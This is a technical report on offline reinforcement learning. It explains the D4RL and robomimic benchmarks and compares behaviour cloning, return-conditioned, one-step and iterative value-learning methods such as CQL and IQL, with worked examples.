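# Benchmark saturation in offline reinforcement learning: why many D4RL tasks can be solved without iterative value learning

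## Offline reinforcement learning and its standard benchmarks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions that earn more numerical reward over time. Ordinarily it learns by trial and error, gathering new experience as it improves. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, with no new interaction during training. This matters most where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals already hold long records of what doctors did.

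Researchers compare offline RL methods mostly on public suites of simulated tasks, and this report focuses on two of them, D4RL and robomimic. The field's central technique is to estimate how much reward each action leads to, use those estimates to improve the policy, and repeat. On many D4RL and robomimic tasks, however, much simpler methods score about as well.

### A robot and its log

In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. At each time step, its *state* is eleven numbers that give its height, joint angles and speeds. The controller picks an *action*, which is a torque for each of the three joints. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and returns the next state and a *reward*. The reward is larger the faster the robot moves forward, with a small bonus for staying upright and a small deduction for effort. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions,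 written $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is one run from the start until the robot falls or time runs out.

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms maximise a version in which later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount*. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

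Suppose someone trains a hopping controller halfway, runs it for a million steps, and records each step as a row containing the state, action, reward and next state. This log is the *dataset*, and the controller that produced it is the *behaviour policy*, written $\mu$. The behaviour policy need not be a single controller, since a log can mix the output of many, some good and some very poor. An offline RL method receives the log and must return a policy that collects as much reward as possible when run on the robot.

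The simplest way to learn from such a log is *behaviour cloning* (BC), which trains a network to predict the logged action from the state and ignores the rewards. It will reproduce the half-trained controller, including its faults. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists three things that offline RL should add. The first is generalisation, which means using good behaviour seen in one place to act well in another. The second is filtering, which means keeping good behaviour and dropping bad behaviour. This is difficult in a random environment, where a bad decision can turn out well by chance. The third is recombination, or *stitching*. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, a method can learn to go from A to C even though no logged trajectory does so.

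### Values, and actions nobody tried

To do any of this by reinforcement learning a method usually needs a *Q-function*. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

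Here $s'$ is the next state, $T$ is the transition rule that produces it, and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action.

The equation can also be used for training. A method starts with any guess for $Q$, computes the right-hand side for every row of the log, moves the left-hand side towards that target, and repeats. This is called *bootstrapping* because the target contains the method's own estimate at the next state. Levine and colleagues recall the classical guarantees for problems small enough that a table can hold one number for every state and action. The table converges to the true $Q^{\pi}$, and if one then repeatedly switches to the highest-valued action in each state and re-estimates the values, the policy never gets worse and ends up as the best one possible.

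With a fixed log and a neural network, the guarantee fails because of $a'$. The log supplies $s$, $a$, the reward and $s'$, but the new policy chooses $a'$, and it may choose an action the behaviour policy never took. Suppose that in every row where the leg tilts forward, the old controller applied a gentle torque at the knee. The network will still return a value for a violent torque, extrapolated from what it learned elsewhere, and no row of the log can correct it. The improvement step picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so it favours those the network has overestimated. Bootstrapping then copies these errors into the estimates for earlier states. A robot learning online would try the violent torque, fall over, and revise its estimate.

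Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error* and demonstrated it on Hopper. They took DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a Q-network and a policy network together, and had it learn from logged data without access to the simulator. One experiment used the log of a full training run with a lot of random noise added for variety, and another used a million steps from a trained expert. In the most telling experiment, two copies of DDPG trained side by side on identical data, but only one controlled the robot that generated it. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In all three experiments, the offline copy's value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert's log, it soon stopped acting like the expert because it overestimated the value of other actions.

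This difficulty is part of a broader problem called *distribution shift*, the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy would produce. It also hurts cloning. Levine and colleagues quote a bound for a policy that learns from perfectly labelled data but errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of its training states. Over $H$ steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow like $H^{2}\epsilon$, since one mistake takes it to unfamiliar states, where it makes more. If it could instead gather labels in the states it visits, the growth would be $H\epsilon$. For a thousand-step run with an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is a thousand mistakes, which is no guarantee because the run has only a thousand steps, and the second is one mistake.

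Offline RL methods therefore stay close to the data, in one way or another. BCQ, the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, trains a second network to produce actions like those in the log and lets the Q-function choose only among these. CQL (conservative Q-learning), another method that recurs in the comparisons below, leaves the choice of action open and instead pushes down the values of actions that the log does not support. A common general form, which Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, set out, maximises the Q-value minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. If one had the true Q-function, the best policy under this penalty would be

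$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

The new policy is a reweighted version of the behaviour policy. With $\beta=1$, if one action's estimated value is 2 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4 in favour of the better action. When $\beta$ is near zero, the result is close to behaviour cloning. An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps probability zero, however high its estimated value.

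### D4RL

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built D4RL to replace benchmarks that were already saturated. Researchers had been testing offline methods on logs of ordinary online training runs, and a 2019 study by Wu, Tucker and Nachum had found that such data could not distinguish simple baselines from newly proposed algorithms. The suite has 42 tasks in seven domains. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for evaluating the trained policy. Most of the later argument concerns four of the domains.

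The locomotion tasks use Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah, all in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk to a goal in a maze, and it receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must twirl a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball. In Kitchen, a robot arm must put several household objects into a target arrangement, for example with the microwave open and the kettle on the correct burner. The other domains are a simpler maze with a rolling ball (Maze2D), traffic control (Flow) and simulated driving (CARLA).

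The names of the datasets recur throughout the literature. The sizes are those of the first release.

| Group | Dataset | Origin | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | random | runs of an untrained, randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| Locomotion | medium | runs of a policy whose online training stopped early | 1 million |
| Locomotion | medium-replay | everything the learner experienced on its way to medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
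| Locomotion | medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data | 2 million |
| AntMaze | umaze | walks from a fixed start to a fixed goal in the smallest maze | 1 million |
| AntMaze | play | walks between hand-picked places | 1 million |
| AntMaze | diverse | walks from random starts to random goals | 1 million |
| Adroit | human | 25 human demonstrations per task | 5,000 to 11,310 |
| Adroit | cloned | half demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them | 500,000 to 1 million |
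| Adroit | expert | runs of a strong policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Kitchen | complete | people performing all the wanted subtasks in order | 3,680 |
| Kitchen | partial | undirected activity, some of which solves the whole task | 136,950 |
| Kitchen | mixed | undirected activity, none of which solves the whole task | 136,950 |

Fu and colleagues chose the D4RL tasks to test particular abilities. They included locomotion partly for continuity with earlier work, and it tests learning from mediocre and mixed data. They expected methods that stay close to the behaviour policy to fail when the data contain bad trajectories. AntMaze is the main test of stitching. Its data consist of walks to many different places, and Fu and colleagues plotted the trajectories to confirm that the robot had passed through every corridor several times, so the data contain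 the pieces of a solution. Because the only reward is at the goal, AntMaze also tests whether a method can assign credit over hundreds of steps without having to find the goal itself. Kitchen's mixed dataset requires stitching and some generalisation, since the demonstrated paths are complicated and do not join up exactly. Adroit tests learning from small amounts of human data and from narrow expert data.

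Narrow data can mislead a learner, as Fu (2020) shows with a medical example in a blog post also called *D4RL*. If doctors give a drug only to very sick patients, many of whom die, and send everyone else home, a naive learner may conclude that the drug kills, because the log contains no untreated severe cases for comparison.

To make results comparable across tasks, D4RL converts raw returns into a *normalised score*:

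$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{expert score}-\text{random score}}$$

In the original experiments, behaviour cloning earned an average return of 923.5 on hopper-medium. The reference expert, a policy trained with the standard online algorithm soft actor-critic, earned 3234.3, and a policy that takes random actions earned about −20. Cloning's normalised score is therefore $100\times(923.5+20.3)/(3234.3+20.3)$, or 29.0. Scores can exceed 100, as on hopper-medium-expert, where cloning earned 3621.2 and scored 111.9.

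The reference score that counts as 100 differs by domain, which is easy to forget when a paper averages over all of them. In Adroit, it comes from a policy that was trained to imitate people and then improved by reinforcement learning. In AntMaze and Kitchen, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A score of 50 means about half an expert's return on Hopper, reaching the goal in half of the attempts on AntMaze, and completing two of four subtasks on average on Kitchen.

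The D4RL paper also proposes a protocol for tuning hyperparameters, which strongly affect a method's score. A truly offline user cannot try out settings in the simulator, so the paper designates some tasks for tuning and others for final evaluation. For example, one might tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, then report results on Hopper with the settings fixed.

### Robomimic

D4RL has little human data, and its locomotion data come from programs. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a suite built mainly on data from people controlling robot arms. It has five simulated tasks. In Lift, the arm picks up a small cube, and in Can, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another. Square requires more precision because the arm must fit a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms must take a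 hammer out of a closed container, clear a piece of rubbish from the target bin, and pass the hammer from one arm to the other. In Tool Hang, the hardest task, the arm assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it.

The data come from three sources:

- *Proficient-human* (PH) data are, for most tasks, 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, who moves the simulated arm with a smartphone while watching a video stream.
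- *Multi-human* (MH) data are 300 demonstrations from six operators, 50 each: two good, two adequate and two inexperienced. Tool Hang has none.
- *Machine-generated* (MG) data exist only for Lift and Can, because the online algorithm could not solve the other tasks even after much tuning. The authors saved the learner every 600,000 steps and recorded 300 runs from each saved version. Most versions never succeeded, and the last few did so about 70 to 80% of the time.

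The good pair of operators was faster than the inexperienced pair, averaging 143 steps on Can compared with 304. In a diagnostic dataset, Can-Paired, one operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once to put the can in its bin and once to throw it out of reach. A method that uses the rewards should easily tell these apart.

Rewards in robomimic are binary, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and the score is the success rate, with no normalisation. Mandlekar and colleagues ran 50 attempts at regular points in training and reported the best result of each training run, averaged over three runs. They also note that a logged policy network chooses its action from the current state, whereas a person may act on what happened five seconds ago, on habit, or on the awkwardness of the phone controller. The same state can therefore precede quite different actions for reasons not recorded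 in the log. The machine-generated datasets don't have this problem. Like D4RL's locomotion data, they mix skill levels from one learner's history.

### The benchmarks in late 2026

Although much of D4RL's own software has fallen out of use, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues call it "still the default offline RL benchmark" in *Minari* (November 2026), and recent papers continue to use it. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), for example, includes tests on the medium and medium-expert data for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Robomimic is also still in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), which presents a new kind of policy network for robot arms, uses the multi-human data for Lift, Can and Square, 900 demonstrations in all.

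The original datasets, however, depend on unmaintained versions of the simulator and its interface. The D4RL repository's README now directs users to Minari, the non-profit Farama Foundation's open-source library of reinforcement learning datasets. Minari's developers have regenerated D4RL's maze, Adroit and Kitchen tasks on current software, following the original procedures. The foundation states on its *D4RL* page that some datasets differ from the originals, and the differences can be large enough to change a score. Younis and colleagues report that behaviour cloning does better on the new AntMaze data than on the old, especially in the large mazes. On the large "play" maze it scored 20.0, whereas Fu and colleagues had recorded 0.0. The Kitchen labels also need care, because Younis and colleagues describe the partial dataset as never completing the task and the mixed dataset as completing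 it, the reverse of the original description.

The regenerated group does not include locomotion. Minari instead has a new MuJoCo collection with its own skill levels (simple, medium and expert). Its reference experts are stronger, with returns 1.34 times those of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a Walker2d policy that scores 100 on D4RL's scale would score about 67 on Minari's.

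## How much value learning a method does

Behaviour cloning learns no values. At the other end, CQL updates its value estimates a million times in a typical run, while the policy it is evaluating changes. Several families of methods fall between the two.

A problem with two decisions shows what each family can extract from a log. A run starts in state $s_0$. Going left (L) earns nothing and leads to state $s_1$, while going right (R) ends the run with a reward of 0.5. In $s_1$, going up ends the run with a reward of 1, and going down ends it with nothing. Future rewards count in full, so the best plan is left and then up, which earns 1. The log holds 100 trajectories:

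- 40 go left and then down, for a return of 0.
- 40 go right, for a return of 0.5.
- 20 begin in $s_1$ and go up, for a return of 1.

No trajectory contains the best plan, though the log shows each half of it.

### Cloning, with and without a filter

Behaviour cloning picks the policy that makes the logged actions most probable:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

For continuous actions such as joint torques, many implementations minimise the squared distance between the predicted action and the logged one. In the example, half the trajectories through $s_0$ go left and half go right. Of the 60 through $s_1$, 20 go up. The clone therefore goes left half the time and, once in $s_1$, up a third of the time. Starting from $s_0$, it earns $\tfrac12\times 0.5+\tfrac12\times\tfrac13$, or about 0.42, on average.

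Filtered behaviour cloning ranks trajectories by return and clones only the top fraction. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as percentile behaviour cloning, to check whether its own method did anything more sophisticated. The paper tried the top 10, 25 and 40% as well as the full log. It also called percentile behaviour cloning unrealistic as an offline method, because finding the right percentage requires running the resulting policies in the simulator. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) kept the top 10% on locomotion and Kitchen, and every successful run on AntMaze.

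A filter uses rewards only to score whole trajectories. It does not evaluate individual actions, so it cannot separate good decisions from good starting positions. In the example, keeping the top 20% leaves only the 20 trajectories that began in $s_1$. None of them visits $s_0$, so the clone has no data for the first decision and its output there is arbitrary. Keeping the top 60% works better because it adds the 40 trajectories that go right, and the resulting clone earns 0.5.

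### Asking for an outcome

Return-conditioned supervised learning keeps the whole log and gives the network an extra input, the outcome that followed each action. Writing $\omega$ for the outcome, Emmons and colleagues state the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t,\omega_t)$$

Outcome-conditioned methods also clone the actions in the dataset, but the network receives the outcome as an input, so it can learn from poor trajectories which actions lead to poor results. At test time, the user inputs a good outcome and takes the action the network predicts.

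In Decision Transformer, the best-known version, the outcome is the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, predicts the next action from the last several returns-to-go, states and actions. The user starts a run by setting a target return, such as an expert's, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target on Hopper is 3,600 and the first step earns 3, the next return-to-go is 3,597. Chen and colleagues designed the method to avoid bootstrapping and discounting, and it fits no value function.

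Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary network of two hidden layers that takes the state and the outcome together as input. The outcome is either the average reward over the remaining steps or a goal, which is a state the same trajectory reached later. The goal version relies on prior knowledge that the reward is for reaching a particular place, whereas CQL, for example, has to infer this from the rewards. That advantage matters when comparing AntMaze scores. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists later methods in this family that condition on example trajectories or on statistics of future states.

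Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result has a closed form, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived with Bayes' rule. For a requested return $g$,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_{\mu}(g\mid s,a)}{P_{\mu}(g\mid s)}$$

The policy reweights the behaviour policy $\mu$ by how much more often the requested return followed action $a$ in state $s$ than it followed state $s$ in general. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with a list of returns instead of one, so a user can request a level for each objective.

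So these methods do implicitly hold some information about values, because the ratio depends on the returns that followed each action under the old policy. But it depends on the probability of one particular return, not on the average return, so luck can mislead it. In the example, requesting a return of 0.5 at $s_0$ gives R a weight of $1/0.5$ and L a weight of zero, so the policy goes right and earns 0.5. If the requested return is 1, the formula is undefined, because no logged trajectory through $s_0$ earned 1 and it divides zero by zero. A real network would extrapolate.

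### One round of improvement

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, an earlier paper with the same first author, wrote down a template that fits most of the remaining methods. It starts with $\pi_0=\hat\mu$, a clone of the behaviour policy, and repeats two operations for $k=1,\dots,K$:

$$\text{evaluation:}\quad \hat Q_{k-1}\approx Q^{\pi_{k-1}}\qquad\qquad \text{improvement:}\quad \pi_k=\mathcal I(\hat Q_{k-1},\hat\mu,\mathcal D)$$

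Evaluation estimates the Q-function of the current policy from the logged data. The improvement operator $\mathcal I$ then uses that estimate to produce a better policy that still resembles the behaviour-cloned policy. With $K=0$ rounds of these two steps, the method would be behaviour cloning. With $K=1$, it is the *one-step method*, which estimates the Q-function of the behaviour policy and improves on the cloned policy once.

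"One-step" counts improvements of the policy. It does not mean that the method looks only one time step ahead, and it certainly does not mean that the method does without values. The usual way to fit $\hat Q_0$ is to bootstrap, by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s',a')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',a')-\hat Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where the $\hat Q$ inside the target is a slowly updated copy of the network. The next action $a'$ comes from the log. This is the whole difference from the training described earlier, in which the new policy chose $a'$. The five items in each row (state, action, reward, state, action) give this kind of update its name, SARSA.

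In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, the one-step method uses 500,000 gradient updates to train the behavior-cloned policy, 2 million for the Q-network and 100,000 for the final policy. The iterative method starts from the same trained Q-network and updates it another 200,000 times, so about ten elevenths of its value fitting happens before the policy first improves.

They tested three improvement operators. The simplest, a stripped-down version of BCQ, draws $M$ actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest estimated value:

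$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_j}\hat Q(s,a_j),\qquad a_1,\dots,a_M\sim\hat\mu(\cdot\mid s)$$

There is no policy network to train. $M$ limits how far the resulting policy can move, since no action can become more than $M$ times as likely as it was in the clone. The tested values of $M$ ranged from 2 to 100.

Another operator is the penalised objective described earlier, with the clone standing in for the behaviour policy:

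$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\mu(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\mu)$ over the new policy's actions. It becomes very large if the policy favours actions that the clone almost never takes. It penalizes the policy much less for dropping actions that the clone does take, which is desirable when half the logged data is bad.

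The last operator is *exponentially weighted cloning*, also known as advantage-weighted regression:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\exp\!\big(\beta\,(\hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

$\hat V(s)$ is the average value in state $s$, and $\hat Q-\hat V$ is the action's *advantage*. With $\beta=3$, an action whose advantage is 0.5 gets about 4.5 times the weight of an average one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues capped the weights at 100 to keep training stable.

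In theory, the KL penalty and exponential weighting lead to the same policy, the $\mu\exp(\beta Q)$ given earlier, with $\beta=1/\alpha$. In practice, the KL penalty requires Q-values for whatever actions the new policy proposes, including some missing from the log, whereas exponential weighting requires them only for logged actions. Even with the KL penalty, a wrong value can affect the policy only once, because it is never used in a training target.

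In the example, evaluation gives $s_1$ a value of 1/3 under the behaviour policy, since a third of the visits go up. L is therefore worth 1/3, while R is worth 0.5. Improvement that takes the best logged action in each state goes right at $s_0$ and up at $s_1$, and earns 0.5 from $s_0$. The new policy never reaches $s_1$, because its action at $s_0$ was chosen using the old value of $s_1$, which assumes that only a third of visits go up.

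A gentler policy improvement step does better here because it relies less on the estimated values. Exponential weighting with $\beta=3$ still goes left 38% of the time, and once in $s_1$ it goes up 91% of the time, so it earns about 0.65.

If the log has 80 up-trajectories instead of 20, two thirds of the visits to $s_1$ go up, the estimate for L rises to 2/3, and a single round finds the best plan. In general, if the behaviour policy goes up in $s_1$ with probability $p$, the one-step estimate for L is $p$, and choosing the action with the highest estimate gives the optimal plan exactly when $p>\tfrac12$. With 40 trajectories going down, that takes at least 41 going up. The one-step method can therefore fail even when the log contains every step of the optimal plan, if the behaviour policy usually goes down in $s_1$.

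This requires bootstrapping. A one-step method can instead fit $\hat Q$ to the logged returns, which is the Monte Carlo approach. All 40 trajectories that went left earned no reward, so this method values L at zero however many other trajectories start in $s_1$ and go up. The bootstrapped estimate reaches 2/3 because it pools every visit to $s_1$, wherever the trajectory began. So even a method with one round of improvement can do some stitching if it bootstraps.

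### Many rounds

With $K=2$, the method runs evaluation again, this time on the policy that goes right and then up. Under that policy $s_1$ is worth 1, so L is worth 1. The second improvement switches the first action to L, and the policy earns 1. A third round would make no further change.

| Method | Earned from $s_0$, 20 up-trajectories | Earned from $s_0$, 80 up-trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.42 | 0.58 |
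| Filtered cloning, top 20% | no data at $s_0$ | no data at $s_0$ |
| Return-conditioned, best return seen at $s_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-step, Monte Carlo values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-step, bootstrapped values | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two or more rounds | 1 | 1 |

The one-step and iterative rows assume that policy improvement picks the best logged action. With the larger log, plain cloning beats return-conditioning because the clone goes left half the time and benefits from the good behaviour in $s_1$, which no trajectory through $s_0$ contains.

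A chain of such decisions can require another round for each decision. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) cites a worst-case bound on the number of rounds that grows with the number of states times the number of actions. The paper adds that far fewer rounds often suffice in practice, and that stopping after one can help prevent overfitting, as early stopping does when training an ordinary network.

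From the second round on, the policy being evaluated differs from the one that produced the data. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and it brings back the problem of actions missing from the data. The example avoids this problem because its log contains both actions in both states.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish two ways of running many rounds. Their *multi-step* method has five rounds, each with 20,000 policy updates and 200,000 Q-network updates, so that each estimate has time to settle. Their *iterative* method has 100,000 rounds, each with one policy update and two Q-network updates. Most published methods follow the iterative pattern, known as *actor-critic*, in which the policy network is the actor and the Q-network is the critic. These methods differ mainly in how they keep the actor near the data.

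TD3+BC does it in the actor's objective. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, a standard online actor-critic algorithm, and added a cloning term:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q(s,a)|}$$

The division matters because returns vary widely in size between tasks. If the average value in a batch is 250 and $\alpha$ is 2.5, then $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the value term has a typical size of 2.5. For actions between −1 and 1, the squared difference is at most 4, so neither term dominates. The method uses $\alpha=2.5$ for every task, and its only other change to TD3 is to rescale each state variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic trains as it does online, with targets that use the actor's own next action. *Revisiting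 the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which extends the method under the name ReBRAC, calls it a de facto standard baseline.

CQL puts the restraint in the critic. In the actor-critic form given by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, each round fits

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big]$$

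where $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target for the current policy. The first term lowers values on actions the policy takes and the second raises them on actions in the log. If one could fit every state and action separately, the solution would be

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

In a state with two actions and $\alpha=1$, if the policy picks the first action 90% of the time, compared with 30% in the log, that action's estimated value drops by 2. The policy picks the other action 10% of the time, compared with 70% in the log, so that action's estimated value rises by about 0.86. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is about 1.7 too low. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated average value is a lower bound on its true value, so the policy no longer gains by exploiting overestimates. Many implementations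 replace the policy's average in the first term with a smooth maximum over all actions, $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$.

A method with many rounds does not necessarily get further from the behaviour policy's values than a method with one. Eysenbach and colleagues show this for a close relative of CQL that uses a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, in place of squared error, and applies the penalty to $\log(Q+1)$. With the penalty's weight set to 1, the fitted value is $Q=y\,\mu/\pi$. The next target averages these values over the policy's own actions, and $\pi$ cancels:

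$$y(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\frac{\mu(a'\mid s')}{\pi(a'\mid s')}\,y(s',a')=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,y(s',a')$$

The right-hand side is the Bellman equation of the behaviour policy. However many rounds the method runs, its targets converge to $Q^{\mu}$, and the actor ends up maximising $\log Q^{\mu}$ with a KL penalty, which is a one-step method. The proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, positive rewards and exact targets. CQL in practice violates all three assumptions to some degree, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that practical versions of CQL and one-step methods do not always behave alike. In their experiments, the theory still predicted the behaviour of ordinary CQL at commonly used settings. The number of rounds in a method's code therefore limits how far it can move from the behaviour policy's values, and a strong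 penalty can keep it well below that limit.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is harder to classify because it trains no policy while it learns values. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) wanted to combine the safety of the one-step method, which evaluates only logged actions, with the improvement that many rounds allow. They started from the SARSA update and changed the statistic it estimates.

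An ordinary squared-error fit finds the mean of a set of numbers, because errors above and below count the same. An *expectile* comes from an uneven squared error:

$$L_2^{\tau}(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbb 1(u<0)\big|\,u^2$$

Numbers above the estimate get weight $\tau$ and numbers below get $1-\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$ the result is the mean. At $\tau=0.9$ an error on the high side costs nine times as much as an equal error on the low side, so the estimate moves up towards the largest numbers. IQL fits a state value $V$ to an upper expectile of the Q-values of the logged actions, and then fits $Q$ to the reward plus that state value:

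$$L_V=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[L_2^{\tau}\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\big]$$

IQL needs two networks because a high outcome can come from a good action or from good luck. Suppose an action returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its true value is 0.5, but the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 0.9, so a method that applied the uneven loss directly to outcomes would overrate the action. IQL uses the ordinary squared error for $Q$, which averages over chance, and the uneven loss only for $V$, where the variation comes from the choice of action.

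In the example, suppose again that a fraction $p$ of the visits to $s_1$ go up. The two actions there are worth 1 and 0, and the expectile is the point where the weighted errors balance:

$$\tau\,p\,(1-V)=(1-\tau)(1-p)\,V\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(s_1)=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

With the original log, $p$ is 1/3, and IQL compares $V(s_1)$ with the 0.5 on offer for going right.

| $\tau$ | Value of $s_1$ | Better first action |
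|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | right |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | left |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | left |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | left |

At $\tau=0.5$, IQL is a one-step method and makes the same mistake as other one-step methods. It starts to find the best plan somewhere between $\tau=0.6$ and $\tau=0.7$. IQL chooses L whenever $p>1-\tau$, so the one-step method needs a behaviour policy that goes up more than half the time, while IQL with $\tau=0.9$ needs one that goes up more than a tenth of the time.

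Kostrikov and colleagues prove in general that the state value never falls as $\tau$ rises, and that as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best action that the behaviour policy ever takes, assuming the best such action at every later step too. They write that the parameter spans "the entire spectrum of methods between SARSA" and Q-learning, which always backs up the best available action. They do not recommend raising $\tau$ all the way to 1, because the fit becomes harder as $\tau$ grows. When $\tau$ is close to 1, the fit rests on a few heavily weighted rows, and in effect the user has to tune $\tau$.

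IQL belongs with iterative value learning, except near $\tau=0.5$, though descriptions of it can sound contradictory. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, liken it to the one-step method because both learn SARSA-style, and explain the expectile as the addition that allows dynamic programming over many steps. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) says that it works without explicit policy improvement steps, while Kostrikov and colleagues count it among the multi-step methods. These descriptions are compatible because the improvement happens in the value updates, which don't depend on the learned policy. For $\tau$ above 0.5, each update of $V$ favours the better actions, and the next update of $Q$ carries that preference one step back in time. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* also calls IQL's estimates conservative, which is true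 only relative to a maximum over all possible actions, since they are optimistic relative to the one-step method.

A small maze in the IQL paper shows the effect over more than two decisions. The maze is U-shaped, with a reward of 10 at the goal, and a quarter of moves end in a random place. The dataset contains one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step method learns the value of each square for an agent that moves mostly at random. These values drop to nearly zero a short distance from the goal, and the resulting policy is poor. With $\tau=0.95$, IQL's estimates nearly match the optimal values.

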